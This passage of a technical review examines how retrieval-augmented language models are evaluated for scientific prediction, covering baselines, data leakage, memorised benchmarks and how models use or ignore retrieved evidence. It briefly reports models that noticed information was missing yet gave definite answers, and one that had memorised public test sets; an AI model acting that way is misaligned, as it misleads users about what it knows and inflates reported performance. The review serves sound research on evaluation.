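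To show whether a language model is worth using, a study needs to compare it with a strong model that uses no language, is properly tuned and gets the same rows. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. They fitted regressions to 20 diabetes patients at a time, using priors from a language model. The RMSE was 0.846, which was 13% lower than the 0.972 from a fixed prior centred on zero, but less than 1% lower than the 0.852 from a zero-centred prior whose width was set from the data.

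Busch and colleagues used an even simpler baseline, a linear model that only counts the characters in each SMILES string. When this baseline was given 1,000 examples, a language model with all the chemical information hidden never clearly outperformed it.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when the answer to a test case reaches the model through the knowledge base, the prompt or the training data. Most of the controls above don't detect it. For example, a passage that contains the measured strength of the test mix will improve predictions much more than a random passage, and the result will look like strong evidence that retrieval helps.

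The most direct form of leakage is a knowledge base that contains the test answers. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes a system that translates database code with the help of stored past translations. In the original split, 264 of the 367 test cases (72%) had the same correct answer as a training case. The team removed this overlap by putting all cases with the same answer on the same side of the split. It could not also keep cases on related subjects together, because that would have joined 96% of the data into one group.

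Near-duplicates among the retrieved cases are harder to spot. A laboratory may cast several samples from one batch of concrete and crush them at 7, 28 and 90 days. If the 28-day result is the test case, a model can estimate it closely from the 7-day and 90-day results in the knowledge base. This does not matter if users will always have such records, but it exaggerates the accuracy for new recipes. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of sorting purchases into categories, found that duplicates between the training and test sets raised the accuracy of trained text models by 0.8 to 8.6 points.

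The usual remedy is to split the data by group, so that all rows from one batch, laboratory or publication are either in the test set or outside it. For molecules, the group is often the scaffold, meaning the rings and the links between them. Chan and colleagues split their data by scaffold and retrieved similar molecules only from the training part.

Youwai, Phutthananon and Kongkitkul (2026), in *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines*, measured the effect of the split on an engineering task. They collected 2,854 tests from six sources and predicted the highest density a soil can reach when compacted.

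| How they split the tests | R² for density |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.824 |
| By group, such as the original publication or the US state | 0.727 |
| With a whole source held out | 0.520 |

Not all of the drop is due to leakage, since a new source may contain different soils. But an engineer with soil from a new site should expect results closer to the lower figures. Before the analysis, the team also excluded two datasets in which each apparently genuine test was followed by about nine near-copies that differed only in the fourth to sixth decimal place.

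Leakage can also change which method looks best. In *Refnd* (2026), a neural network beat a linear model by 0.065 in correlation on a peptide prediction task under a random split. Under a stricter split that kept similar peptides from appearing in both the training and test sets, the linear model was slightly ahead. Retrieval systems are especially prone to leakage because they look for the nearest stored case.

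Some teams delete stored near-duplicates of test questions. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) removed stored mathematics problems whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.90 with a test question. The closest remaining match scored 0.898, and the average test question still had a stored neighbour at about 0.85. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. For concrete, the cut-off should apply to the ingredient amounts instead of embeddings.

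A model may also have memorised a public test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep generating text after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out test questions that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with the correct answers. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. That correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without memorising them.

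Busch and colleagues tested whether models had memorised measurements by checking how often the models got the first three digits right without being shown any examples. For three public chemistry datasets, this happened at most 0.33% of the time, close to the 0.13% for data released after the models' training. For atomic weights, which the models have certainly memorised, the rate was at least 95%. The public datasets were therefore not memorised digit by digit, but the test can't exclude approximate recall.

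Memorised answers can also hide a benefit from retrieval. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) found that language models answered 31 to 78% of the questions in standard retrieval tests correctly without retrieved passages. That leaves less room for retrieval to improve the score.

Testing on data released after a model's training cutoff is the best protection against memorised test sets. Six of the 20 datasets used by Ma and colleagues were first released after all five language models had finished training. A late release date is not always enough, since some of the measurements may have appeared in an earlier paper. Testing each new model also requires newer data.

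The researchers' own choices can also bias the result. They can try several prompts, numbers of passages and error measures, then report the combination in which retrieval does best. Setting the main comparison, test rows and criterion for success before the first run prevents this. If a control later turns out to be faulty, the researchers can repair it and report the change, as *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* did with its passages. Zou and Liu specified a test of their priors in advance, on six datasets chosen by a rule. They reported the result as "PARTIAL" because their rule for when to trust the language model had accepted a harmful prior.

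## Accuracy gains from retrieved text and retrieved measurements

Many systems put retrieved passages and retrieved measured cases into the same prompt, so a rise in accuracy does not show which of the two helped. Chan and colleagues tested them separately on the same molecules, and the measured cases helped far more.

### Predicting the properties of molecules

Their nine prediction tasks come from MoleculeNet, a standard collection of chemistry datasets. Six have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a molecule can cross the blood-brain barrier. The other three have numerical answers: solubility in water, the energy of dissolving in water, and the preference for fat over water. The team ran six language models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, the chemistry model ChemDFM, and three small open models (Llama 3.2, Mistral and Qwen3).

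In the baseline, the prompt contained only an instruction and the molecule's SMILES string. The team then added up to three kinds of context: the five retrieved passages, the five similar molecules with their outcomes, and the description of the molecule, which lists its names, chemical groups and 15 computed properties such as molecular weight.

The table gives the ROC-AUC averaged over the six models and multiplied by 100, so that random guessing scores 50. BACE is an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease, and the task is to predict which molecules block it. The ClinTox and Tox21 tasks are about toxicity, HIV is about blocking the virus, and SIDER is about side effects. The last row is the average of the six models' published scores with all three kinds of context.

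| Added to the prompt | Blood-brain barrier | BACE | ClinTox | HIV | Tox21 | SIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| Passages found with the SMILES string | 49.6 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Passages found with a better query | 57.9 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Five random molecules with outcomes | 59.7 | 55.8 | 54.3 | not run | 51.3 | 50.3 |
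| Five similar molecules with outcomes | 73.3 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| All three kinds of context | 72.1 | 69.3 | 58.8 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 53.0 |

Passages found with the raw SMILES string lowered the barrier score by about 6 points. Adding keywords and the molecule's name to the query raised it to 2 points above the baseline. Chan and colleagues write that this expanded query improved all six tasks, but their table shows that ClinTox fell from 50.5 to 50.2. The other five tasks improved by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Because there was no random-passage control, even these small gains may not come from the passages' content.

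Five random molecules with known outcomes raised accuracy on the barrier task more than the best passages did. Five similar molecules raised it almost 14 points further, so most of the gain came from choosing similar molecules rather than from seeing solved examples.

Adding everything at once was worse than adding only the similar molecules on all six tasks. The gap was under 1 point on ClinTox and SIDER but more than 4 points on HIV and Tox21. The passages and descriptions may have made the models rely less on the five outcomes that mattered.

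Scores also differed widely between models. Without any context, ChemDFM scored 79.0 on the barrier task, while the other five averaged 51.1, which is close to guessing. With all three kinds of context, Qwen3 rose from 53.0 to 80.1 and Mistral from 46.1 to 74.6. ChemDFM fell slightly, to 78.1, and Llama 3.2 stayed at 48. Retrieval therefore helped most when the model was large enough to use the added context and did not already have the knowledge.

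The strongest conventional models for these tasks are graph networks, neural networks that work directly on a molecule's atoms and bonds. Two of them scored about 85 on the barrier task, 5 points above the best language model, though another family of graph networks scored only 72 to 74. On ClinTox, the best graph network scored 90.4 and the best language model 63.3. Chan and colleagues took the graph networks' scores from an earlier paper, so the test set-ups may differ slightly.

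On the numerical tasks, the full context reduced the error of every language model. Mistral's RMSE for the energy of dissolving in water fell 67%, from 12.6 to 4.1. The baseline answers were often far outside the normal range, and much of the improvement came from a few examples showing the model what that range is. The best language model reached 2.6 and the best graph network 2.0. The separate tests of text and similar molecules covered only the yes-or-no tasks, so how much each contributed to the numerical gains is unknown.

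An earlier system, MolRAG (2025), also retrieves similar molecules as in-context examples. Its developers found that step-by-step reasoning, which Chan and colleagues did not try, can improve the predictions further.

### Why similar measured cases help

Similar cases usually have similar outcomes, so a few of them together already contain a rough answer. The oldest way to use this is the nearest-neighbour average. It takes the k most similar past cases, with outcomes y₁ to yₖ and similarities s₁ to sₖ, and predicts

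ŷ = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₖyₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ).

Suppose the three past mixes most like a new concrete mix reached strengths of 36, 40 and 44 MPa, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The forecast is their similarity-weighted average, (32.4 + 32 + 22) / 2.2, or about 39.3 MPa. For a yes-or-no task, the same formula with 1 for yes and 0 for no gives the weighted share of similar past cases whose outcome was yes.

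Chan and colleagues used Tanimoto similarity to pick the five molecules. Software turns each molecule's structure into a fingerprint, a long list that records which small structural features the molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Chan and colleagues tried several kinds of fingerprint for each task and kept the one that worked best on separate validation molecules.

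ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases. A passage saying that small, fat-soluble molecules enter the brain more easily changes that ranking only if the model works out how small and fat-soluble each molecule is. If the system retrieves the same passage for every case, as it tends to for concrete mixes, the text alone cannot distinguish the cases. Retrieving five similar cases instead gives the model different examples for each new case, along with their outcomes.

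The neighbour average has a weakness too. If all three retrieved mixes contain more water than the new one, their average underestimates its strength. Boosted trees can correct for this because they learn the effect of water from the whole table, and on the UCI concrete data their error was about half that of nearest neighbours. A language model could in principle make the same correction using pretrained knowledge that concrete with less water tends to be stronger. If it can do so reliably, it should predict strength from the retrieved cases more accurately than their plain average does.

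### Whether the language model beats the average

Chan and colleagues do not report the average of the retrieved outcomes, so their results do not establish whether the language models improved on it. Tests in *MOTIF* (2026) suggest that they may not. In these tests, GPT-4o predicted the band gaps of two-dimensional perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, measured in electronvolts (eV). The test compounds differed from those in the training data, which makes the task harder.

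| Method | Error (eV) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no examples | 0.552 |
| Best of 15 ways of prompting without retrieval | 0.461 |
| GPT-4o with compounds found by BM25 or embeddings | above 2.4 |
| Average of the retrieved band gaps, without the model's own prediction | about 0.30 |
| Conventional machine-learning baseline | about 0.12 |

The last two figures are calculated from percentages in the paper, which reports that the average had an error 149% higher than the conventional baseline. The average still beat every way of asking GPT-4o. Retrieval through text search made GPT-4o more than four times worse, because the search returned compounds with similar names but very different band gaps. GPT-4o is from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

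A language model can beat the average only if its pretrained knowledge adds something to the retrieved cases, and that knowledge varies by property. Busch and colleagues asked nine language models to predict three molecular properties without any examples. For solubility in water, which is much studied, the largest models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 with the true values. For a molecule's preference for fat over water, the correlation was about 0.3 to 0.4. For the energy needed to split a molecule into its atoms, it was about 0 for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached about 0.53. Retrieved measured cases should therefore help more with properties that people have written little about.

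Examples can also make predictions worse. The team put 60 randomly chosen molecules in the prompt and told the models to carry out the neighbour method themselves by finding similar molecules among the examples, ranking them and computing a weighted average. The models did worse than with no examples in about half of the comparisons. With 1,000 examples, the largest models beat their no-example results in eight of nine cases. A few dozen poorly matched examples most likely pull predictions away from what the model learned in training without providing enough data to replace it.

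In *From Knowledge to Action*, a hackathon team gave GPT-5-mini example crystals with the same structure as the target but one element swapped, and told it to reason by analogy ("A is to B as C is to D"). The model often interpolated between the examples' values instead, much as a neighbour average does. The team tested only four materials, and accuracy varied widely between them.

A study of retrieved cases cannot separate the value of the data from the value of the language model unless it reports the plain average of the retrieved outcomes beside the model's prediction. Reporting this average takes almost no extra work.

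### Records from materials processing

Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models*, tested retrieved records on 22 tasks from materials science and manufacturing. Some concern crystal properties, and others concern process details, such as the right temperature for sintering (baking a powder until it fuses) or the size of the melt pool, the puddle of liquid metal that a laser makes in metal 3D printing.

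The team presented 942 cases one at a time and revealed each true outcome only after the prediction. It compared a language model alone, the same model with similar records from a fixed library, and a system called MatRecall. MatRecall searches the library and also stores every past case, with its prediction, outcome and error, to retrieve later. For each task, the team also ran a specialised model, which it did not update during the test.

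| Mean absolute error | Model alone | With library records | MatRecall | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness under pressure (bulk modulus, GPa) | 42.0 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| Sintering temperature (°C) | 228.6 | 195.4 | 162.3 | 167.5 |
| Melt-pool length (µm) | 671.6 | 277.6 | 91.7 | 174.3 |
| Melt-pool depth (µm) | 117.9 | 73.9 | 46.6 | 73.8 |
| Particle size of indium phosphide (nm) | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

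The model did better with library records than without them on 21 of the 22 tasks. With the records, it beat the specialised model on only five tasks, including naming a crystal's symmetry, listing the starting materials for a synthesis and putting the synthesis steps in order. Copying from a good precedent often gives the right answer on these tasks. The specialised model did better on every numerical task, though only slightly for melt-pool depth.

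MatRecall beat the specialised models on 11 tasks, but it had an advantage because only it could use each new outcome. An engineer who can collect new outcomes could also retrain a conventional model on them.

Most of the benefit came from cases closely related to the test case. In a follow-up experiment on 15 tasks, the improvement was 4% for the first case from a given material or process and 20% once at least one earlier case from the same group was available, compared with a system that searches the library but stores no new cases. The larger gain is legitimate for a factory that makes many similar parts, but it would overstate accuracy for an entirely new alloy. Storing the system's reasoning made little difference, since a version that stored only the cases and their outcomes performed within 0.4% of the full system.

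The team then stopped the feedback and tested 429 cases from groups that the system had not seen. On bulk modulus, the library cut the error from 32.1 to 15.3 GPa, and adding stored cases cut it to 13.5. Stored cases without the library gave 33.8, no better than the model alone. On sintering temperature, library records raised the model's error from 145 °C to about 191 °C. For unfamiliar materials, the retrieved temperatures were apparently a worse guide than the model's general knowledge.

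The main comparison has no baseline that uses randomly chosen library records or the plain average of the retrieved values. The 13 underlying datasets are public, so the language model's training data may have included some of the answers, although the model's poor scores without retrieval suggest that it recalled few of them.

### Chemistry questions of different types

Zhong and colleagues tested text retrieval on a much wider range of chemistry tasks. The average gain was 17.4%, but the effect of retrieved text varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with five retrieved passages for three OpenAI models. The reaction questions are multiple-choice. A predicted numerical property counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value.

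| Task | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College chemistry facts | 49.2 → 52.8 | 74.6 → 73.9 | 85.8 → 85.5 |
| Textbook calculations | 9.7 → 8.8 | 5.0 → 8.6 | 40.8 → 43.6 |
| Yield of a reaction | 25 → 39 | 43 → 47 | 31 → 42 |
| Solvent for a reaction | 23 → 41 | 35 → 49 | 42 → 50 |
| Temperature of a reaction | 18 → 28 | 33 → 43 | 48 → 63 |
| Numerical property of a molecule | 18 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

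Retrieval did not improve the two stronger models' results on college facts, probably because they had already learned them. It helped all three models with questions about reactions, where the knowledge base includes patents that describe how chemists ran similar reactions. Such a patent is more like a measured case than a textbook rule, and it could describe the exact reaction in the question. The four smaller open models did not improve consistently on these questions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for example, fell from 22 to 15 on yields and from 17 to 15 on temperatures.

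Retrieved text did not help any of the three models on numerical properties, the only task in the table that requires estimating a measurement without answer options. ChemLLM, a model trained on chemistry, lost the most, falling from 60% correct to 15%. The instructions may be part of the cause. Without retrieval, the instruction was to answer directly. With retrieval, it was to answer "based on the given document", but few documents contain the property of the molecule in question. A model that follows this instruction will either copy an irrelevant number or give up its own better guess.

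Each reaction and property score is based on 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. GPT-4o's 4-point gain on yields could be due to chance. The team did not use random passages as a control and ran most of the models only once.

Zhong and colleagues also point out a limit of searching by meaning. A chemist predicting a reaction's yield would look up the yields of reactions of the same type, but the search retrieves text that resembles the question and may match compound names instead.

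Text retrieval can also add nothing when the task is easy. In *Exploring Retrieval-Augmented Language Modeling for Material Prediction of Vehicle Components*, Wagner (2024) asked GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral which materials 100 car parts, such as brake discs, are made of. The knowledge base held about 32,000 Wikipedia articles. Human judges rated the answers because no list of correct ones existed. They gave the models good ratings without retrieval, and neither simple retrieval nor a version with extra checking questions changed the ratings significantly.

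### Outcomes of new experiments

Textbook facts and common car parts are in a model's training data, but the results of new experiments are not. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all published after March 2025. The model reads what the researchers set up and measured in each experiment, then predicts what they found. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice, 32% need an answer in words and 28% need a number within a range set by experts.

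Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, each working within their own speciality, answered about 20% correctly. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on questions answered in words, and lowest on questions answered with numbers.

The team then added background knowledge in several ways, without using a search system. It also switched off web search so the models couldn't find the published results.

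| Background in the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Facts chosen by experts | Up about 3 points on average (1.2 to 5.8, depending on the model) |
| The same facts, minus those the model already knew | Lower than with the full list for nearly all models |
| Facts written by the model itself | Usually lower than with no background |
| The experts' facts plus the model's own | Rarely better than the experts' facts alone |

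The three-point gain is small, even though the conditions were favourable. The experts took most of the facts from earlier work cited in the paper that reported the experiment, so they knew the outcome when choosing what was relevant. An automatic search would not have that advantage, but it could find measured results from similar experiments, which may be more useful than background facts.

The second row shows that text can help even when the model already knows the facts in it. Every model could already answer questions about more than 70% of the experts' facts, yet removing those facts lowered accuracy. Repeating a known fact may direct the model to the knowledge that matters for the question. But removing facts also shortened the list, and the team did not test irrelevant facts of equal length, so the study cannot separate the effect of repeating known facts from the effect of length.

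When models wrote their own background, they often introduced mistaken or irrelevant claims and then relied on them. The same problem could arise whenever a model writes its own search query or summarises what it knows before making a prediction.

The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of their stated confidence or how predictable they rated the outcome. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Adding the experts' facts improved the models' accuracy but left their stated confidence almost unchanged.

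### An irrelevant knowledge base

A search that returns the wrong material can be worse than no search. Jiang and Karniadakis (2025) tested this in *AgenticSciML* with a group of language-model agents that design neural networks for scientific problems. The agents propose a design, criticise it, write the code, measure the error and try to improve the best designs so far. Their knowledge base describes 70 methods from published papers. Before each new design, a search agent can pick one entry that seems useful, or none.

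The agents had to design a network that reproduces a curve with a sudden jump, using 200 data points. All three versions started from the same design, which had a mean squared error of 0.283, and ran for six rounds.

| Knowledge base | Best error after six rounds |
|---|---|
| Full, with normal search | 0.0015 |
| None | 0.0034 |
| Full, with a random entry each time | 0.0303 |

Filling the knowledge base with random entries made the final error about nine times as large as it was with no knowledge base. The agents tried to work the unrelated methods into their designs and added complications, some of which they later removed. With no knowledge base, they still found a good design, but after more false starts.

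The advantage of relevant entries over none is less certain, because the team ran each version only once, on a single problem. The agents' results vary a lot. In another of the paper's problems, the three first-round designs had errors of about 0.002, 0.08 and 24. A twofold difference between single runs could easily be luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for a ninefold difference.

Unlike the normal version, the random version returned irrelevant entries and did not let the search agent return nothing. A version that picks at random but can return nothing would show how much of the harm came from forcing an entry into every design.

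## How models use, misread or ignore retrieved text

The random entries in Jiang and Karniadakis's test did harm because the agents tried to use them. Relevant passages often fail to help, too. When the search returns several passages for the example concrete mix, each can stop being useful at any of four points between the search and the forecast.

- Irrelevant. The passage explains how water affects the flow of fresh concrete and has nothing on strength.
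- Not selected. The passage reports a test of nearly the same mix, but the model bases its answer on another one.
- Misapplied. The model copies a strength of 52 MPa from the passage, although the laboratory tested that sample at 90 days and the question is about 28.
- Overruled. The passage gives 52 MPa for this kind of mix at 28 days, but the model answers 35 because its pretrained knowledge suggests a lower figure.

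Prediction error alone doesn't show whether a model used, misread or ignored the retrieved text. An expert in the field has to compare the passages with the model's answers, and the largest test of this kind comes from medicine.

### An expert evaluation in medicine

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts trace how language models used retrieved evidence in answering 200 questions. Half of the questions came from real patients and half were case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. The experts checked whether each passage supported any of 1,924 essential facts, about ten per question, drawn from their own reference answers. In total, the experts made 80,482 judgments.

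Only 21.8% of the passages supported an essential fact, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
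| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Answers judged factual, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers judged factual, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The 16 retrieved passages together covered 40.7% of the facts essential to a good answer, and the passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%. Most of the facts missing from the cited passages were therefore never retrieved. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since a model can draw on a passage without citing it.

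Misapplied evidence is harder to count, but Kim and colleagues give an example. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose. The study measured how the body processes the drug, not whether the dose was safe. A reader who checked only that the reference existed and mentioned 400 mg would have accepted the claim.

Retrieval also made the models leave out essential facts. When the search missed the evidence for such a fact, Llama included the fact in 46.7% of cases without retrieval and 39.4% with it. When the model cited the evidence, the share rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The models seem to have relied on the retrieved passages at the expense of correct knowledge from pretraining. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues grouped the facts by what the model cited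 in the answer with retrieval, and a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite evidence for it.

The team then tried to fix the search and the selection of passages. A model wrote out its reasoning about the case, the system used that reasoning as the search query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The exam questions come from five public tests, and the clinical cases come from the medical journal JAMA.

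| Model | Exam questions, ordinary retrieval | Exam questions, improved retrieval | Clinical cases, ordinary retrieval | Clinical cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved system beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models that Kim and colleagues tested, but it did not help the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. They suggest that strong models already know most of what standard medical sources contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead. Because these tests consist of established knowledge and published cases, a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol would be a fairer test of retrieval for a strong model, as a laboratory's unpublished records would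 be for concrete.

In a follow-up on clinical cases, doctors still judged 36.3% of the passages cited by the improved system irrelevant. In one child's case, the model favoured parvovirus before it had read any evidence, so the search returned evidence on parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

### Whether relevance carries over into the answer

If better passages reliably produced better answers, engineers could tune the search and ignore the rest. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, tested this with web search questions whose relevant passages human assessors had already marked. They defined the utility of the retrieved passages as

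utility = (quality with passages − quality without) / quality without.

If an answer scores 0.60 without passages and 0.66 with them, the utility is 0.10. A negative value means the passages made the answer worse. The team then calculated how strongly utility correlated with the passages' relevance.

The correlation between passage relevance and answer quality was positive but small, and it shrank as the prompt held more passages. Better search methods still generally gave better answers. The study used one small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and scored each answer by its similarity to the passages that the assessors had marked as relevant. An answer on the right subject would therefore tend to score well, and two answers that differ only in a number would get nearly the same score. The link between relevance and accuracy could well be weaker when a model predicts a measured quantity.

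### What passages change inside the model

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared models' hidden states with and without a passage in the prompt, using three open models and four sets of questions. The hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes from the prompt just before it writes the first word of its answer. Relevant passages left it nearly unchanged. Passages taken from an unrelated question changed it most, and the more it changed, the more often the model declined to answer.

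The team tested how this affected the answers Google's Gemma 3 gave to trivia questions. They called a question easy if the model could answer it without any passage, and hard if it could not.

| Passage in the prompt | Easy: right | Easy: declined | Hard: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| On the subject, but without the answer | 8.5% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
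| Unrelated | 1.7% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

When given an unrelated passage, the model declined nearly every question it could have answered from memory. The base version of Gemma 3, which had no instruction training, still answered 89.4% of the easy questions correctly with the same passages. Yeh and Li conclude that instruction training suppresses the model's own knowledge when the passage is useless.

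They also argue that relevant passages mostly confirm what the model already knows and have little influence on hard questions, because the hidden state barely moves. The table doesn't fit the claim about hard questions well. Hard questions are those the model got wrong without a passage, and it got 65.2% of them right with a relevant one, so a small shift in the hidden state can evidently change the answer. It still got 27.8% wrong, failing to use evidence that was in the prompt.

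Some of those failures may come from conflicts between the passage and the model's pretrained knowledge. Yeh and Li found that a model's later layers, the last stages of its computation, give more weight to pretrained knowledge and limit the influence of the passage. In earlier studies that they review, some models kept their original answers and others relied almost entirely on the passage. A model should replace a wrong answer when the passage gives a sound measurement, but keep a correct one when the passage describes a different kind of concrete. The same conflict can arise between a variable's name and the solved examples in the prompt.

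### Rare facts and calculations

Retrieval helps most with rare facts, because pretrained knowledge of them is often missing or unreliable and one sentence can supply them. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained language models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a known set of texts, so that they could distinguish facts absent from training from facts learned unreliably. Retrieving texts from a model's training data gave 72 to 92% of the gain from retrieving new ones, so much of the benefit came from supplying facts that were in the training data but not learned reliably.

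A knowledge base with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement. These models are small, and larger ones memorize more, so the figures may not carry over to current systems.

Calculations are different because the model has to do the working itself, even when a passage supplies the formula. Suppose a handbook says that a mix with a water-to-cement ratio of 0.45 reaches 45 MPa at 28 days and loses 4 MPa for every further 0.05. For the example mix, the model has to divide 175 kilograms of water by 350 of cement to get 0.50, see that this is 0.05 above the handbook's ratio, and subtract 4 MPa to get 41 MPa. It also has to check whether the rule covers this type of cement. Retrieval helps with none of these steps, which fits the small changes on textbook calculations in the chemistry tests of Zhong and colleagues. Singh and colleagues did not test arithmetic,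 so their results aren't directly comparable.

### Answering without enough information

A relevant passage may not contain enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if a definitive, plausible answer follows from them. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 the "page not found" error is named after. A passage explaining that the error means a missing web page is relevant but insufficient, while a passage that names the room at CERN is sufficient.

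The definition of sufficiency does not require the passage to be correct, so sufficiency can be checked before anyone knows the answer. Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for this check, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

Ideally, a model with insufficient passages would answer from reliable memory or say that it doesn't know. In the tests, retrieval improved the models' overall accuracy but made them less willing to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. The Gemini drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a model that declines every question is probably reacting to the prompt instead of judging its own knowledge.

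Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, had the largest rise in wrong answers. According to Rashtchian and Juan, it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. The questions with insufficient passages may also have been harder, so the passages may not explain the whole rise.

Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would also discard many correct answers. The larger models still answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by a lucky guess or by combining the passage with what they knew. Joren and colleagues therefore used the sufficiency check and the model's stated confidence together to predict which answers would be wrong, and withheld those. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%.

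Newer models also answer when they should not, although the evidence comes mostly from tests without retrieval.

- *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models solve complete problems well but seldom decline incomplete ones. Some noticed in their reasoning that information was missing and gave a definite answer anyway.
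- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models trained to reason at length with their ordinary versions. The reasoning versions were worse at declining, relative to how well they answered.
- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models pictures and instructions for a robot. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models declined 2.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 declined less often when it had more reasoning effort.

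Gemma 3 erred in the other direction in Yeh and Li's tests, so designers have no single tendency to correct for. Prompt wording probably matters a great deal too, as the refusals in *In RAG We Trust?* showed.

Retrieved passages almost never contain enough information to determine the strength of a new concrete mix, but the engineer still wants a number. Instead of declining to answer, a model can give a wider range when the retrieved evidence is thin, such as 30 to 50 MPa rather than 38 to 42. A model that becomes more confident with any added text will narrow the range when it should widen it.

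### Shuffled experimental results

A model may repeat retrieved past results in its reasoning without using them to make its prediction. An experimenter can test this by keeping every case and outcome in the prompt but pairing the outcomes with the wrong cases. If the model does as well as it did with the correct pairs, its success came from pretrained knowledge.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran this test in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, on the search for genes that affect a given property of human cells. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes from more than 18,000, and it received the measured effects of its earlier picks before choosing again. A gene with a large enough effect counted as a hit.

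In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with newer models on a different task. In each of ten rounds, the models picked 100 of about 8,000 genes, looking for those that visibly change cells under the microscope. The table shows the average number of hits. Because the tasks differ, only figures from the same study are comparable.

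| Study and model | True results | Shuffled results | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: Llama 3.1 | 36.5 | 39.1 | not run |
| Gupta and colleagues: Qwen 2 | 27.8 | 30.0 | not run |
| Gupta and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 | not run |
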